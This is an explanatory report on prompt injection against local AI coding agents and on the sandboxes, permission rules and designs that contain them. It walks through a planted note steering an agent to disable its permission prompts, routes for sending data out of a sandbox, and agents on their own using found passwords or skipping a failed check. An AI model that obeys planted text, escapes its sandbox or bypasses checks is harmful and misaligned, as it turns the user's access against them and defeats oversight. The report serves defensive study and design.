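# How AI agents can be manipulated into running harmful code or switching off protections on a user's device, and what limits it

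## How an AI agent acts on a user's computer

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as reading and editing files, running commands and fetching web pages. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples that run on a personal computer, and Microsoft builds agents into its code editor, Visual Studio Code. People mostly use these agents to write and repair software, but they can do much more because they work through the command line, a text window where a user types instructions to the computer instead of clicking.

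An AI agent reads web pages, code libraries, bug reports and shared project documents while it works, and strangers wrote much of this text. If a stranger has planted instructions in it, the agent may follow them as if the user had given them. It may then run the stranger's program on the user's computer or switch off one of the computer's protections. How this happens depends on the steps the agent takes to carry out the user's request and on what the computer allows it to do.

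### The loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, passes text to the model, carries out the tool calls it writes and applies the permission rules. For the agents discussed here, the harness runs on the user's computer, while the model usually runs in a data centre.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI built the cycle. The harness adds the user's request to a longer text, the prompt, and sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something, such as run a command and report the output. The harness carries out the tool call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model, repeating this until the model returns a message with no tool call. A single request can lead to hundreds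 of tool calls. When the user sends another message, the harness sends it to the model along with the earlier messages and tool calls.

The user's request is a small part of what the model receives. According to Bolin, Codex first adds general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the limits on files and network access, guidance on when to ask permission, any standing instructions the user has saved, and the name of the current folder. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it, but nothing in the harness forces the model to respect that role. Microsoft makes the more general point in its guide for Visual Studio Code users, *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, that instructions guide an agent's behaviour but do not enforce anything. The output of a tool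 call joins the same prompt, so a file written by a stranger and the user's request both reach the model as text.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user asking the agent to fix a project's failing tests (small programs that check whether the main program behaves as it should). The agent might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The user didn't specify any of those files or commands. The agent chooses each step based on earlier results, which makes it useful on unfamiliar projects but also gives a project's contents a lot of influence over what it does.

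### Whose rights the commands have

What a program may do on an operating system depends largely on the account that started it. When someone launches an agent, the harness and the commands it starts run under that person's account. *Your coding agent has your keys*, an essay on a personal blog, describes this as inheritance, in which the agent gets the user's identity because the user opened it.

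Vendors openly describe how much access their agents have. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex runs by default with a real user's permissions and "can do everything the user can do". Anthropic promotes this access to users: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." The makers of Conductor, another product that runs agents on the user's machine, tell customers that its agents work directly on the system without sandboxing, and add that most users have no problems with this.

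An agent that repairs software needs the user's copy of the project, the user's programming tools and often the user's access to other services. But the rights that allow the repair extend far beyond the project. In *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools*, GitLab, which runs a platform for storing and sharing code, lists what its local agents can access. The agent's file tools are limited to the project, but the shell commands it runs through the command line can open every file the user can open. The agent can also make network requests and read nearly all of the session's environment variables, which are named values that programs use to pass settings to one another and which often include passwords. GitLab warns that an attacker could use this access to steal passwords, source code and personal files, and could use exposed credentials to get into other systems.

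Developers' machines hold many such credentials. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* mentions keys for online services, logins for cloud accounts, access tokens saved in project folders, and SSH keys, which are files that let their holder log in to other computers. File permissions do little to protect credentials from commands the agent runs. On Linux, for instance, Anthropic keeps Claude Code's login tokens in a file that other accounts on the machine cannot read, but this does not stop the agent's commands, because they run under the user's own account.

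An agent can also change settings. Claude Code can ask the user before its file tools access anything outside the workspace, the project folder where the agent is allowed to work. Anthropic notes that this boundary is only a request for permission, and that a command the user approves "can still write anywhere your user account can".

An account without administrator privileges generally cannot change settings that govern the whole machine. Wiesen encountered this limit when building protections for Codex, because the Windows Firewall rules the design required generally needed an administrator's permission to install. Vendors also deliberately restrict agents with a sandbox, a set of limits on which files and networks a program can reach, enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine. In its default mode, Codex can read files almost anywhere, write only within the workspace, and use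 the internet only if the user allows it. Claude Code's sandbox is also stricter about writing than reading. According to Anthropic's online documentation in May 2026, sandboxed commands could by default read the entire computer except for certain denied folders.

Some agents run in the cloud instead of on the user's computer. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the cloud version of Codex runs in isolated containers that the company manages, with no access to the user's own system. A hijacked cloud agent can still damage a project or an online account, but not the user's computer.

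### Planted instructions and code execution

Prompt injection is an attacker's attempt to override or manipulate a model's instructions by inserting text. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts these attacks by what the attacker controls. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's main user and types the text in. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls documents, web pages or other material that the model takes in while it works.

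Direct injection matters much less on a personal computer than in a company's public chatbot, because a person at the keyboard with the user's rights can run a command without going through an agent. Indirect injection is the serious case because, as NVIDIA notes, the attacker and the user can be different people. The attacker needs no account on the machine and no contact with its owner, only some text that the agent will read. NVIDIA regards this as the primary threat to coding agents and says the text might be in a malicious project, a change that an outsider proposes to an honest project, the instruction files that agents load when they start, or the replies of a connected service. Microsoft adds that authorising a service does not make its contents safe to obey.

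Code execution is an attacker's ability to run commands or programs of their choice on someone else's machine. Attackers have traditionally needed a flaw in some program to get it, such as a memory error that makes the program treat incoming data as instructions. They don't need such a flaw with coding agents, which "perform arbitrary code execution by design", in NVIDIA's words, because an agent has to run a program to check whether its repair worked. Harness designers also tend to provide one general tool for running commands, because it covers many routine tasks that would otherwise need separate tools. NVIDIA warns that anyone who can influence the model's output may be able to run commands if that output controls the tool.

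Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, advises designers to consider the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the system's tools. If an agent can run commands with the user's full rights and no sandbox, the attacker could do almost anything that someone sitting at the user's keyboard could do. This is the worst case, and it doesn't indicate how often attacks get that far.

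### A test repair that goes wrong

Suppose a developer downloads a project and asks an agent to fix its tests. The agent runs them, reads the errors and starts opening files. One file is a note added by a stranger, and it steers the agent towards turning off its permission prompts. These prompts ask the user to approve an action before it runs.

The harness appends the note to the prompt, as it would any other file. If the model does not follow the note, the repair continues and the setting stays unchanged. If it does, its next output is a tool call that would change the setting. The model cannot change anything by itself. Depending on its rules, the harness may refuse the call, ask the developer, carry it out, or pass it to a classifier that decides in the developer's place, which is known as automatic approval.

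If the change goes through, the agent returns to the tests, fixes them and reports success. The developer has the working tests they asked for, but the agent now runs commands without asking anyone. If the next note it reads contains harmful instructions, there will be one less safeguard to stop it from carrying them out.

In this example, the agent has weakened a protection but has not yet run any of the attacker's code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes more than twenty default rules for actions its classifier should block, which cover these two outcomes separately. Running code copied from an outside project falls under acting on things the agent has no basis to trust. Disabling logs or modifying the agent's own permission settings falls under degrading the system's security.

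A hostile program does its harm by running, and a sandbox can confine it. A changed setting may be only one line in a text file. It does no immediate harm and can look like routine configuration, but it may stay in place long after the session ends. Either outcome can also lead to the other. With the prompts off, an attacker's program can start without asking the user, and a program running with the user's rights can change the user's settings.

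### The agent's protections and the device's

The agent's own protections include the permission prompts in the example, its sandbox, and its stored settings, such as allow rules, which let a type of action run without a prompt. These protections come with the agent and govern only what the agent does. Microsoft distinguishes approval, which determines whether an action can run without confirmation, from a sandbox, which determines which resources a running process can reach. The operating system enforces the sandbox, but it counts as one of the agent's own protections because the harness or the user's settings determine whether there is one.

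The device has its own protections, which also apply to other programs. Antivirus software looks for malicious programs, a firewall limits network connections, and Windows and macOS check programs downloaded from the internet. Microsoft tells users that an agent's sandbox does not replace endpoint security, the security industry's term for products of this kind.

Endpoint security cannot replace the agent's protections either. Antivirus software is built to recognise malicious programs, but an agent that edits its own settings because of a stranger's note is a legitimate program making an ordinary change. Whether the user wanted that change depends on what they asked the agent to do, which antivirus software cannot determine.

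The two groups also differ in how easily an agent can alter them. Changing device-wide protections often requires an administrator's password, but an agent's own settings are frequently stored in ordinary files. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, has settings files where users can list commands it may run without asking, with scopes ranging from an organisation's policy to one person's preferences. A command with the user's rights may be able to rewrite such a file unless the harness or the sandbox protects it. The note in the test-repair example targets the agent's settings.

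### Four causes of dangerous actions

An agent can switch off a protection without any attacker being involved. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- **Overeagerness.** The agent understands the goal and goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a password it happened to find.
- **Honest mistakes.** The agent misjudges how much an action affects, and takes a shared resource for one that exists only for testing.
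- **Prompt injection.** Planted instructions redirect the agent from the user's task to the attacker's.
- **A misaligned model.** The agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for it.

An action that an agent takes on its own can look the same from the outside as one it was manipulated into taking. In one case that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a command for releasing software failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with the check skipped. If a planted note had caused the second attempt, the command might have been identical.

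Anthropic's engineers conclude that blocking the action is the defence in all four cases. That seems right, but evidence about one cause does not fully apply to another. The engineers tuned their classifier to overeagerness and honest mistakes because internal testing had supplied real examples of both. Injection differs from an honest mistake because an attacker can design it to get past a check, study the check first, and try again after a failure. This report is about injection, and the other causes matter mainly because they can produce the same actions and are the source of much of the published data on dangerous actions.

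## Why planted instructions are hard to rule out: the theoretical arguments

Prompt injection works because the model receives the user's request and a stranger's text as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, from which it predicts the next token. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as F(p‖d), where F is the model and p‖d is the prompt p joined end to end with the data d. For an agent that fixes bugs, p is the instruction to fix the problem and d is the bug report, which a stranger may have written. If the report also contains instructions, the model can judge whose they are only from the text.

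Simon Willison, a software developer, named the problem "prompt injection" in 2022, after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Greshake and colleagues gave an early account of the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), showing that attackers could reach real applications by planting text in material the applications would later fetch.

### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

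Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, a visitor can change what the command does by typing SQL where the site expects a name. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer writes the command with a gap in it, and the database treats whatever the visitor types as a value for the gap, never as part of the command.

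This works because SQL has a grammar, which lets the database's parser tell code from data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that natural language has no such grammar. Developers also train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls it dangerous to compare the two attacks. Developers who think they are alike may look for an equivalent of the parameterised query, and there may never be one, because inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare, after a decade of breaches pushed developers towards safer defaults. David C expects a similar wave of breaches if developers build models into most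 applications without planning for prompt injection.

Developers can label outside text as data, and David C accepts that this makes injection harder. But the labels are usually tokens too, so an attacker can imitate them.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, tried to turn the argument into a theorem. They consider a model that converts trusted and untrusted text into numbers in the same way. If both kinds of text are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate for guessing from the numbers which kind a text is equals ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Any overlap therefore leaves some error. The untrusted text also enters the computation that chooses tool calls, and training can cover only a finite number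 of the countless ways to phrase the same content. They conclude that nothing inside such a model can guarantee that its control decisions, such as whether to authorise a tool, stay the same when only the encoding of the untrusted text changes.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's summary of it, which says that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible. A model that obeyed every planted instruction, however it was phrased, would satisfy the property used in the theorem, so that property is not the same as resistance to injection. The paper also assumes without proof that the two kinds of text still overlap deep inside the model, though its measurements on one small model fit this assumption. Nor does the lack of a guarantee show how often attacks succeed. In the paper's test of five attack techniques on two models, both models refused every time.

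Pant and colleagues exempt designs that enforce the separation, including checks outside the model. They also exempt *ASIDE* (2025), which changes the model itself by rotating the numbers that represent data, so that the same word is represented differently in an instruction than in a document. Separation improved in the *ASIDE* experiments, but this does not prove that the model will never act on a planted instruction.

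Even perfect separation would leave two difficulties for an agent that repairs software. Some instructions in a project are legitimate, such as a note on how to run the tests, so the agent cannot ignore them all. A stranger can also mislead the agent without giving it instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that false data can still end up in the arguments of a tool call, which are the details the model fills in, such as which file to change.

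### The confused deputy

Programs could be tricked into misusing their permissions long before agents were built on language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its own folder, where it kept usage statistics. The same folder held the company's billing records. A user asked the compiler to save some debugging output and named the billing file as the destination. The compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file, which the user had no right to do, and the billing records were lost.

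Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and had no way to keep them apart. Security engineers call this kind of permission ambient authority. A program always holds it, and it applies to every request without the program having to specify which permission it is using or for whom.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and grants access to it. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file and so could not give one to the compiler. University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, describe a version for modern systems in which a separate launcher with few rights opens the output file and passes the open file to the compiler.

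An agent with a shell has a great deal of ambient authority, because its commands run with the user's permissions whether it is following the user's request or instructions planted by someone else. Similarly, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions someone has authorised.

David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's programmers knew which of the compiler's writes were for the user and only lacked a way to express it. But an agent chooses its next command from a prompt that mixes the user's words with other people's, and the harness often can't determine whose words led to the command. Capabilities therefore don't prevent the confusion, but they limit the damage, since an agent with access to only one project folder can ruin only that folder.

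### Least privilege

Limiting damage this way follows the principle of least privilege, one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. An agent repairing tests, for example, doesn't need the user's SSH keys. The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program because the agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody knows at the start exactly what it will need.

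Saltzer and Schroeder's principles of fail-safe defaults and complete mediation also apply directly. Fail-safe defaults means listing what a program may do instead of what it may not, because a mistake in a list of permissions tends to show up as a refusal, which someone notices. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. A harness can check the command an agent asks for, but once the command is running, it may open many files without the harness checking them. Saltzer and Schroeder also advised scepticism towards systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, which is very similar to what an allow rule does.

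David C repeats a strict version of least privilege from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A coding agent that opened a stranger's file would have only the stranger's rights on the user's computer, which are usually none, so it could not run tests.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof about a rule of this kind. It compares an agent with an imaginary twin that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if it leaks only what the twin would also leak. The proof shows that any plan is secure in this sense if the software around the model withdraws every tool an injected instruction could call, no later than the first untrusted read, and never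 gives the tools back. It assumes that the attacker sees the agent's outgoing messages but not their timing, that each injection is a single call, and that the secrets don't affect when the model obeys.

The proof doesn't apply to the agents discussed here. It covers leaks but not hijacking, where the agent takes a harmful action without revealing anything. It also requires a plan fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted, whereas Codex and Claude Code choose each tool call after seeing the result of the last. The twin loses its tools too, so an agent can pass Dongol's test and still fail to do the user's job.

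### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offered a simpler rule for people who combine tools themselves, which is to avoid giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally all at once. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into fetching private data and sending it out.

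The rule is about data theft and only partly covers code execution. If the computer in the previous section's test-repair example had no network connection, the agent would no longer have the trifecta, but the stranger's note could still lead it to delete the project or turn off its permission prompts. Those outcomes require only untrusted content and a tool that can change something. However, an agent that reads strangers' text and runs commands without a sandbox on an ordinary connected computer nearly always has the trifecta, because its commands can read the user's files and open network connections.

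Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. Until researchers can make models reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

Changing state includes running programs and editing settings. An agent that needs all three properties should at least work under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. The test-repair agent needs all three if it runs on the developer's own machine. To remove A, the developer could limit it to files by trusted authors, as Meta does with a hypothetical coding agent for its internal systems. Running it on a machine with no private data or valuable access would remove B, and having a person confirm each change would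 restrict C. An agent may also switch between combinations during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems.

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison argued that Meta's diagram was wrong to mark the combination of untrustworthy inputs and changing state as safe, because it can do harm even without private data. This objection matters less on a personal computer, which ought to count as a sensitive system itself. It matters more when an agent works in a test environment that contains no secrets and other people later run the program it produces, because a planted instruction can alter that program. Meta also says that designs that satisfy the rule can fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without thinking.

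### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. It builds on Willison's 2023 "Dual LLM" proposal. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder.

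A privileged model receives the request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder. An interpreter made of ordinary code runs the program. A second, quarantined model with no tools reads the email and returns an address. Instructions hidden in the email never reach the privileged model, so they cannot add a step to the program.

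Planted instructions could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, which was a flaw in the Dual LLM proposal. CaMeL's interpreter therefore records where each value came from and checks it against a policy. The policy might allow a reminder to go only to addresses the user already trusts, and the system can ask the user about any other address.

The guarantee about the steps is called control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as keeping the agent's execution within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data may influence which of the plan's branches the agent takes but can't add new ones. The guarantee doesn't cover the values that pass through the plan, which are left to the policies. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) shows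 why this matters for agents that operate a screen. False information on a web page can steer such an agent down a harmful branch of a valid plan, and policies for mouse clicks are hard to write because what a click does depends on what is under the pointer.

The gap is more serious for a coding agent. A fixed plan might be to run the tests, ask the quarantined model for a repair, apply it and run the tests again. Planted instructions can't add a tool call to this plan, but the quarantined model writes the repair after reading untrusted text, and the last step runs that code. A policy against running code derived from untrusted text would close the gap, but it would also prevent the agent from doing the task.

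The measured costs fit this analysis:

- **Policy checks.** In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated assistant tasks, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that CaMeL with its policies switched on completed 18 of 48 tasks, or 37.5%, with each of the two models tested.
- **Planning in advance.** Foerster and colleagues left the policies out and kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a benchmark of desktop computer tasks.
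- **Several agents.** Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one protected agent passes text to another, because the second agent treats the text as its user's instructions. Their repair keeps trusted instructions and untrusted values in separate channels. It makes the agents less useful, but the loss tends to shrink as models improve and is modest for the strongest.

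*SPA* (2026), which describes a related design, attributes the loss to the tasks themselves, because many legitimately require actions to depend on outside data. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. *Trident* (2026) assigns this work to a third model that never receives tool results or the planner's proposals, and uses ordinary code to check every model's output. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, whom Willison quotes, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees while both the agents and their defences rely on the current class of language models. They instead propose narrower agents with less freedom to act.

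### Repeated attempts

Many defences offer a low failure rate instead of a guarantee. Whether that is enough depends on how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and 100 attempts, this is about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
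|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The table shows the arithmetic behind Willison's remark that 99% is a failing grade in application security. Each person's risk depends on how the attempts are spread. If 100 people's agents each read a planted note once, there is a 63% chance that at least one is hijacked, but each person's own risk is still 1%.

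Attempts may not be independent, so the attacker's overall chance of success could be lower or higher than the formula predicts. Suppose that one note in a hundred always works and the other ninety-nine never do. An attacker who tries a single note 100 times still has a 1% chance, because every repeat gives the same result. Trying 100 different notes brings the chance back to about 63%. An attacker who learns from failures does better than the formula predicts, and David C expects attackers to have to hone their attempts. David C also advises defenders to watch for failed tool calls, which could reveal an attack early and cut the series short. The value of p for a given defence can also vary between benchmarks. *AgentDyn* (2026) measured 1.9% for one defence on an older benchmark and 9.0% on its own.

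Saltzer and Schroeder called the effort needed to defeat a protection its work factor and advised designers to compare it with the attacker's resources. In their example, a four-letter password has 456,976 possibilities. That may be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second can try them all in under half a second. They also warned that many protections don't allow such a calculation. Defenses against prompt injection seem to be among these, because nobody can list all the phrasings an attacker might try.

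### How small the risk can get

The best reply to these arguments is that developers can make p very small by training models to give less weight to instructions in outside text and by adding further checks. If a model follows one planted note in a hundred and a separate check misses one in a hundred, only one note in ten thousand gets through both. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once.

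That multiplication also assumes that the model and the check fail independently. If the check is another language model that reads the same planted text, whatever misleads the first model may mislead the second, and the combined rate could be close to one in a hundred. The calculation should use the check's miss rate on notes that have already fooled the agent. A limit enforced by the operating system complements a model better than a second model does, because it doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is, although it can also have flaws.

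The theoretical arguments show that a model's good behaviour in tested cases does not guarantee good behaviour in others. They don't show that attacks usually succeed or that the remaining risk is too high for every use, and only controlled tests can measure p. David C treats the remaining risk as something to manage, and suggests that a language model may not be a good choice for a system whose security cannot tolerate it. Whether a coding agent can tolerate that risk depends largely on what its commands can reach after the model has been fooled.

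## How sandboxes, virtual machines and separate accounts contain an agent

A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can reach, no matter whose instructions the agent is following. Wiesen explains that in Codex, the operating system starts each command with reduced permissions, and every program the command starts has the same limits.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better models and classifiers make failures less likely, while containment caps the damage, which otherwise tends to rise as people give agents more access. A year before writing this, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, but its developers now routinely work with that level of access.

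### File limits and egress control

A sandbox for a coding agent usually has two parts, file limits and egress control, and each is weak without the other. File limits determine which files a command can read, change or delete, and egress control determines where it can send data.

A sandbox that limits only file changes or only network access can leave a hijacked agent a way to steal data. If the network is open, the agent could read the user's SSH keys and send them to the attacker, since Codex and Claude Code both let sandboxed commands read most of the computer by default. If the network is blocked but commands can write anywhere, the agent could change a file that a program outside the sandbox will run later. NVIDIA gives the example of shell startup files, which run automatically when the user opens a command line. Code in such a file would have the user's full rights, including network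 access. Anthropic gives the same two reasons for using both limits together.

Limits on outgoing network traffic often rely on a proxy, a program that forwards traffic for other programs. Claude Code runs its proxy outside the sandbox, and the operating system blocks other routes to the network. On Linux, a sandboxed command runs in a separate network environment with no connection of its own. On macOS, the system by default blocks connections that don't go to the proxy. The proxy checks the name of the site a command tries to reach against a list of allowed domains, which starts empty. If a command tries to reach a new domain, Claude Code normally asks the user whether to allow it.

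Codex has network access turned off by default. According to OpenAI, turning it on gives commands unrestricted access unless the user also turns on a separate proxy and lists the allowed domains. A user who wants the agent to reach one download site could therefore give it access to the whole internet by changing only the network setting.

Data can still leave a sandbox that only allows connections to listed domains. By default, Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it checks the destination but not what the command sends there. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com, where anyone can store files, can let data out. NVIDIA recommends narrow lists of allowed domains, along with blocklists that an organisation sets and individual users can't override. It also advises limiting which servers a sandboxed program can use to look up internet addresses, because the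 lookups can carry data out.

Keeping secrets out of the sandbox makes these gaps less serious. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to hide, so users must name the ones to protect. They can also have it mask a credential, so that the command gets a placeholder and the proxy substitutes the real value only in requests to chosen sites. A hijacked command could still misuse the credential at those sites but couldn't read it. In the cloud version of Codex, secrets are available during setup, and OpenAI removes them before the agent starts work.

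### Seatbelt, Bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp

macOS includes a sandbox called Seatbelt. The harness starts a command with a profile, a set of rules about files, network connections and other resources, and macOS enforces those rules while the command runs. Codex uses a different profile for each of its sandbox modes. Wiesen notes that Codex generates the profile as text, so OpenAI can change the limits without altering the permissions on the user's files.

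Linux has several tools that each do part of the job:

- **Bubblewrap** gives a command a restricted view of the computer, in which some folders are read-only and others are missing. It doesn't need administrator rights to run.
- **Seccomp** filters system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the kernel, the core of the operating system.
- **Landlock** is a kernel feature that lets a program give up some of its own access to files before it starts its work.

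Codex uses Bubblewrap and seccomp by default. OpenAI's page dates the move to Bubblewrap to version 0.115 and does not include Landlock in the default, although third-party documentation on Mintlify lists it alongside Bubblewrap. Claude Code also uses Bubblewrap and can optionally add seccomp to block Unix sockets, which are channels between programs on the same computer. Blocking them matters because a service at the other end may have far more access than the sandboxed command.

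Codex turns its sandbox on by default and warns the user at startup if Bubblewrap is missing. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. If the sandbox then can't start, for example because a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. A separate setting makes Claude Code exit instead, and Anthropic provides a short test to confirm that the sandbox is working.

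### OpenAI's design for Windows

Codex had no sandbox on Windows when Wiesen joined the team in September 2025. Users had to approve nearly every command, including those that only read files, or let Codex run everything without restrictions. Wiesen looked at three existing Windows features and rejected them all:

- **AppContainer** isolates an app that knows in advance what it will need to access. A coding agent doesn't know this, because a task may call for Git, Python, a build tool or almost any other program.
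- **Windows Sandbox** is a disposable virtual machine with a fresh desktop. It isolates programs well, but Codex has to work on the user's actual project with the user's actual tools. Home editions of Windows also don't include it.
- **Mandatory Integrity Control** assigns trust levels to files and programs, and stops less trusted programs from changing more trusted files. To let a low-trust Codex write in the workspace, OpenAI would have had to mark the workspace as low-trust. Every other low-trust program on the computer could then have written there as well.

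OpenAI's first working design used write-restricted tokens. Windows gives each running program a token that records whose rights it has. If the token is write-restricted, Windows allows a write only when both the user and at least one identity on a second list attached to the token have permission to change the file. OpenAI created a new identity for the sandbox, put it on that list, and gave it permission to write in the workspace, except in certain settings folders.

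This worked for files, but the network limits were weak. The team wanted a sandbox that anyone could install without an administrator's permission, which ruled out firewall rules. Instead, they used settings that sent ordinary programs' traffic to a dead end. A program that ignored the settings could still connect, so Wiesen considered the protection advisory and too risky to rely on.

Windows Firewall also couldn't target only the agent's commands, because it couldn't match a rule to the new identity on the token. A rule against the Codex program would not have covered the Git or Python processes that Codex started, and a rule against Python would have blocked network access for every Python program on the computer.

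OpenAI therefore stopped trying to avoid requiring administrator permission. The current design creates two extra Windows users, and firewall rules block only one of them from the network. Codex runs its commands as one of these two users instead of as the real user. The commands still have write-restricted tokens, so the file limits work as before.

The extra users created new problems. By default, one Windows user can't read another's profile folder, so file reads would often have failed. The setup program therefore grants the sandbox users read access to the folders that commands commonly need. This is slow, so Codex does it in the background. Codex also couldn't reliably start a restricted program as a different user, so OpenAI wrote a small helper program that runs as the sandbox user and starts the commands.

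OpenAI kept the first design as a fallback for computers that can't complete this setup. OpenAI's *Windows* recommends the version with separate users wherever it works, and says the fallback has weaker network isolation.

Wiesen concluded that Windows had no single feature for containing a coding agent, but Microsoft has since started to supply one. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers, a toolkit that lets developers specify what an agent may access and has Windows enforce it. GitHub's command-line agent uses the toolkit to limit the code it generates and runs. The toolkit left preview in October, according to Millward's *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (2026).

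### What each agent can read, write and contact

OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three modes for Codex: read-only, workspace-write (the default for local work) and full access. The table compares them with Claude Code's local sandbox and with the virtual machine that Anthropic built for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work.

| | Can read | Can write | Can contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, read-only | Files almost anywhere | Nothing without approval | Nothing without approval |
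| Codex, workspace-write | Files almost anywhere | The workspace and temporary folders, except protected settings | Nothing, unless the user allows it |
| Codex, full access | Everything the user can | Everything the user can | Anything |
| Claude Code, sandbox on | The whole computer, except denied folders | The workspace, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds, except protected settings | Approved domains |
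| Claude Cowork, virtual machine | Folders shared with the virtual machine | The same folders, unless the user shares them as read-only | Domains on an allowlist |

The sandbox in the Claude Code row covers only the shell commands the agent runs. The agent's tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead, and connected services that run on the computer have the user's full access. Anthropic therefore considers this sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work. It recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox that wraps every process.

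A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, files and running programs. Commands in a local sandbox share a kernel with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in that kernel could let them escape the sandbox. Cowork runs commands in a virtual machine with a separate kernel. Two of its six main isolation mechanisms operate outside that kernel and would keep working even if an attacker took full control inside the virtual machine.

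On the user's computer, Cowork's virtual machine can access only the workspace folder that the user selects and Claude's own settings folder. The user's login credentials stay outside the virtual machine. Users can share a folder as read-only, read-write, or writable without permission to delete. Anthropic chose this fixed boundary because most office workers can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so asking them to approve each one would protect them very little.

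In the original Cowork, the whole agent, including the harness, ran inside the virtual machine. This had a security advantage over Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the limits on each command. Persuasive planted text or a careless approval can cause that process to run a command without those limits. Nothing outside Cowork's virtual machine could grant such an exception.

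But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable. Anthropic moved the harness out and left only the code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help fix the problem. It considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks the agent's code can reach. It also moved local connectors out of the virtual machine, since some of them have to work with other programs on the user's computer. Cowork's limits therefore don't apply to those connectors, and Anthropic lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

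### The test repair inside a sandbox

In the test-repair example, a stranger's note steers the agent towards turning off its permission prompts. Suppose the developer is using Claude Code with the sandbox on. The tests run normally, because they need only the workspace. The agent follows the note and produces a command that would change the settings file.

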